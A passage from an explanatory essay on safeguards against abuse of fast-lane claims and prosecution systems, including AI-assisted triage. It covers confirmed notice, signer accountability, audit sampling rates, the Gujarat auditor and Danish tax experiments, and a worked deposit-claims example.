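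Excluding risky categories goes further by keeping out cases that meet the formal rules but in which silence is weak evidence of agreement. Germany excludes expensive consumer loans, though it relies on the interest rate the lender declares. A triage system should also send a case to a person when the absent party has died, is a child or is too ill to answer. Human review takes longer, which can hurt the people the rule protects if they are waiting for money. The operator can look up deaths in a register, but no register covers everybody who struggles with official letters. Creating one would give dishonest filers a list of easy victims, as the list of unclaimed estates apparently did.

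For everybody else, the operator should send the notice itself and not count it as delivered until somebody has opened it or signed in. New York's clerks already send their own letter, but to an address the creditor supplies. It is better to use contact details that the absent party gave before the dispute began. The Magistrates' Association's *Response to Consultation on the Oversight and Regulation of Private Prosecutors* (2025) suggests at least two written reminders, as well as email or text messages where the person has agreed to them. It also calls for every prosecutor to have a procedure for returned mail, so that a case can leave the fast lane if the notice never arrived.

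Confirmation messages cost little to send, but staff have to deal with the people who never confirm. A filer can also invent an opponent and confirm receipt in that person's name. If a case rests on consent, the operator should therefore ask the person to do something that ties them to the dispute, such as log in to the account that posted the review.

Each filing should also carry the name of a person who answers for it, even if software wrote it. New York's rule that lawyers must affirm foreclosure papers suggests that this can work very well when the signer has a license to lose. But checking filings takes honest filers time, while dishonest ones can hire a signer with nothing to lose. The operator should therefore count filings per signer and question any name that appears on hundreds a day. It can also threaten to remove a filer's access to the lane, a penalty that a large filer cannot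 pass on to an employee and that grows with the number of cases it sends. The Magistrates' Association wants private prosecutors to lose access to the single justice procedure if an inspection finds serious problems.

### Watching the filer as well as the file

An operator with a single database can easily compare all of a filer's cases, as lawyers did with the New York process servers' logs. Courts would need to share records and agree on how to identify the same filer in different places before they could do the same.

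Filers can respond by splitting their cases among several names, as the Texas complaint alleges Solvera did with invented plaintiffs. So the operator should group cases by details that are harder to change, such as the bank account that receives the money. Shared wording exposed many of the fake libel suits, but it will be a weaker clue now that a language model can write every filing differently.

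An unusually low number of objections should also lead to an inquiry, but never to an automatic refusal. If 10% of cases in a lane normally draw an objection, an honest filer with 30 cases has about a 4% chance of receiving none, so about 42 of every 1,000 honest filers of that size would trigger an inquiry. The inquiry can be as simple as telephoning 20 of the people who did not object and asking whether they knew about the case.

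The alarm is much weaker where even honest filers rarely meet objections, as on YouTube. Filers can also plant objections by filing a few cases against friends who object and then give in. Protests made after a decision are harder for filers to hide. In the single justice procedure, defendants who did not know about their case can swear a declaration that cancels the proceedings. The Magistrates' Association wants each prosecutor to publish how many defendants make these declarations or ask to reopen a decision. Guilty passengers may ignore a notice, but if a prosecutor's defendants often swear that they never received one, the prosecutor probably has a problem with its addresses.

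### Holding the money

These checks are more useful if the operator can still stop the payment. A 30-day hold would have kept Nicholas Doveton from emptying Denise Janovtchik's accounts, because a building society raised the alarm 23 days after he obtained the grant.

A hold makes honest filers wait longer, and a dishonest filer will wait too if nobody has told the absent party. A hold therefore needs to be combined with confirmed notice or an audit.

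Some harm lasts even after a decision is reversed. A passenger told the Office of Rail and Road that they had won an appeal against a penalty fare, but that a criminal records check for a job four years later showed a conviction for fare evasion. The passenger reported never receiving any court papers. A refund does not undo the effect of a conviction on a job application, so a fast lane that can damage someone's record needs a longer delay than one that only moves money.

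### How many cases to check

A small random sample can show that something is wrong with a lane. If 2% of approvals are bad and a check always exposes them, 150 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98^150). The size of the lane hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

| Share of approvals that are bad | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | If a check exposes only half of them |
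|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The railway cases fit the second row. If the 59,000 had arrived evenly from 2020 to 2023, there would have been about 1,230 a month, or 2% of the 63,000 cases the procedure now handles monthly. Someone who checked 150 random files a month against the 2016 order would probably have found a railway case in the first month. At ten minutes a file, that is 25 hours of work a month. The real cases did not arrive evenly, so finding one might have taken a few months longer.

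The courts had no such sample. The Crown Prosecution Service can stop a private prosecution, but it usually learns of one only when a defendant refers it. In 2023–24 it received 32 referrals and stopped 20 of the cases, according to the UK government. Private prosecutors, who include public bodies such as the vehicle licensing agency, dealt with about 325,000 defendants in 2023, or roughly 10,000 for every referral. We can infer little about the other cases from the 20 that were stopped, since people refer the cases they think are wrong.

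Finding one bad case is much easier than estimating how many there are. If 150 checks turn up three, the best estimate is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5.7%. If they turn up none, the true share could still be as high as 2%.

Checking 150 of 63,000 cases is an audit rate of 0.24%, which is also too low to deter fraud. If a false entry gains the filer $2,000 and audits expose four out of five false entries, the audit condition requires a penalty of more than $1 million. An operator that wants to deter fraud has to audit a fixed share of cases, concentrate audits on filers who have set off other alarms, or impose penalties that most filers could not pay.

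### Who pays the auditor

An audit can only be as reliable as its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the state had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already looked strict. An auditor who filed a false report could lose certification, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

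The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a random half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

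At the ordinary plants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, while the back-checks found 59% over the limit. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

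The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The central fund paid about 45,000 rupees per audit. Ordinary plants reported paying 24,000, but that did not cover the cost of taking the samples. The audits mattered to the factories because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. An accurate audit of a triage system would probably have much less effect if the filers it caught faced no consequences.

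Process servers work for the creditors whose papers they deliver, and OneWest hired the consultant who reviewed its foreclosures, so both had a conflict of interest like the Gujarat auditors'. Courts could assign process servers by lot and pay them from filing fees. In AI triage, auditors who work for the operator also have a reason to report that the system works. A regulator could choose the auditors instead and have someone else repeat a fifth of their checks.

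### What the auditor can compare

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter warning of a possible audit.

The auditors found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax office, and on 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2%, but nearly nine-tenths of it came from the remaining 5% of income.

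According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, low evasion in rich countries has more to do with this outside reporting than with honesty. Part of the gap between 0.3% and 37% could come from audits missing some kinds of evasion, or from differences between the people who earn each kind of income, but these are unlikely to explain all of it.

A triage system should therefore spend its audit time on the facts that only the filer supplies. Canada's immigration department confirms letters of acceptance with the schools, so a forger would do better to fake a bank statement that nobody checks. An operator that starts checking claims against an outside record should expect cheating to move to whatever remains unconfirmed.

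People who had been audited also declared more of their self-reported income the following year. The warning letters had a similar effect, which was stronger when they stated a higher chance of an audit. Announcing the audit rate may therefore deter some filers before the first check, provided they believe the announced rate.

### A claims system before and after

A hypothetical company holds tenants' deposits. Landlords file 10,000 damage claims each month, averaging $300. The landlord enters the tenant's new email address, and software sends notice of the claim there. If the tenant does not object within 14 days and an AI system finds that the photos match the repair bill, the landlord gets the money. If the tenant objects, an employee spends an hour on the case and, we assume for simplicity, always decides correctly.

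Suppose 500 claims are bad. In 300 of them the landlord deliberately entered a dead email address, and the other 200 are honest mistakes. Tenants who receive the notice contest 10% of valid claims and 60% of bad ones. The company then automatically pays 8,930 claims, of which 380 are bad. This can happen even if the AI system works perfectly, because a genuine photo of a stain does not show who caused it.

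Now suppose the company adds the safeguards. A program first checks that the tenancy exists and that the claim is on time and no larger than the deposit. Claims against tenants who have died go to an employee. A named landlord or agent signs each claim and faces a penalty of $7,200 if it proves false. The company sends the notice to the phone number and email address the tenant gave when paying the deposit, and 90% of tenants confirm they have seen it. Employees decide the remaining 10% of claims.

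The company holds the money for 30 days instead of 14 and uses that time to audit a random 5% of the undisputed claims. It calls the tenant and the repair firm, which exposes four out of five of the false claims it audits. Under the audit condition, the penalty and the audit rate are just high enough to make a false claim unprofitable. Software also groups claims by bank account and flags any account with many claims and no objections.

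| Per month | Before | After, if nobody is deterred | After, if deliberate false claims stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| Claims an employee examines | 1,070 | 2,519 | 2,321 |
| Share approved without an employee | 89% | 75% | 76% |
| Bad claims paid | 380 | 173 | 69 |
| Money wrongly taken from tenants | $114,000 | $51,900 | $20,700 |

The audits catch few bad claims, only seven a month in the middle column. Most of the improvement there comes from notices that reach the tenant. In the last column, it also comes from landlords who stop filing bad claims. In that case, the company pays $50,000 a month for about 1,250 extra hours of work at $40 an hour, and tenants keep $93,000 more. The table leaves out the entry check, the signatures and the account comparison, which would probably reduce the losses further.

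### Does this destroy the speed?

Even with all eight safeguards, the fast lane in the example saves three-quarters of the roughly 10,000 hours a month that a company would need to examine every claim. Employees handle more than twice as many cases as before, but most of the safeguards run on software and take no staff time.

The landlord waits 16 days longer, which costs about $1.30 in interest on a $300 claim at 10% a year, though the delay may be harder on a landlord with bills to pay. But a waiting period takes no staff time, which is what a fast lane is meant to save, and the German payment-order court is very efficient even though its enforcement orders take six weeks.

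The objection is stronger when the operator can't reach people. If only 60% of the tenants confirmed the notice, employees would have to examine nearly half of all claims. The company could collect better contact details at the start of the tenancy, or it could check some of the unconfirmed claims more briefly, but the briefer checks would let more bad claims through.

The case for checking claimants instead of individual claims is stronger when each claim is worth very little. An hour-long audit makes no sense for a single YouTube claim, but YouTube could check a random sample of the songs in a new claimant's catalogue before it pays any royalties.

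Where the only other party is the institution, as with an insurance claim for spoiled food, most of the safeguards for absent parties are unnecessary. The insurer needs eligibility checks, comparisons across claims and some random audits. A month's delay would not be justified, because it would stop only a few small frauds and would hurt every honest family waiting to replace its food.

When one party to a fast-lane case is absent, the operator usually pays for the safeguards and the absent party benefits. A deposit company that looked only at its own accounts would save the $50,000. A regulator or legislature may therefore have to require the checks. In England and Wales, the government consulted in 2025 on a binding code, inspections and a public register for private prosecutors. In June 2026 the justice minister said in a written answer, *Private Prosecutions* (Sackman, 2026), that the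 government was still considering the responses. The UK government's *ORR independent review of train operator revenue protection practices* (2026) promises a common framework for railway prosecutions by the end of the year.
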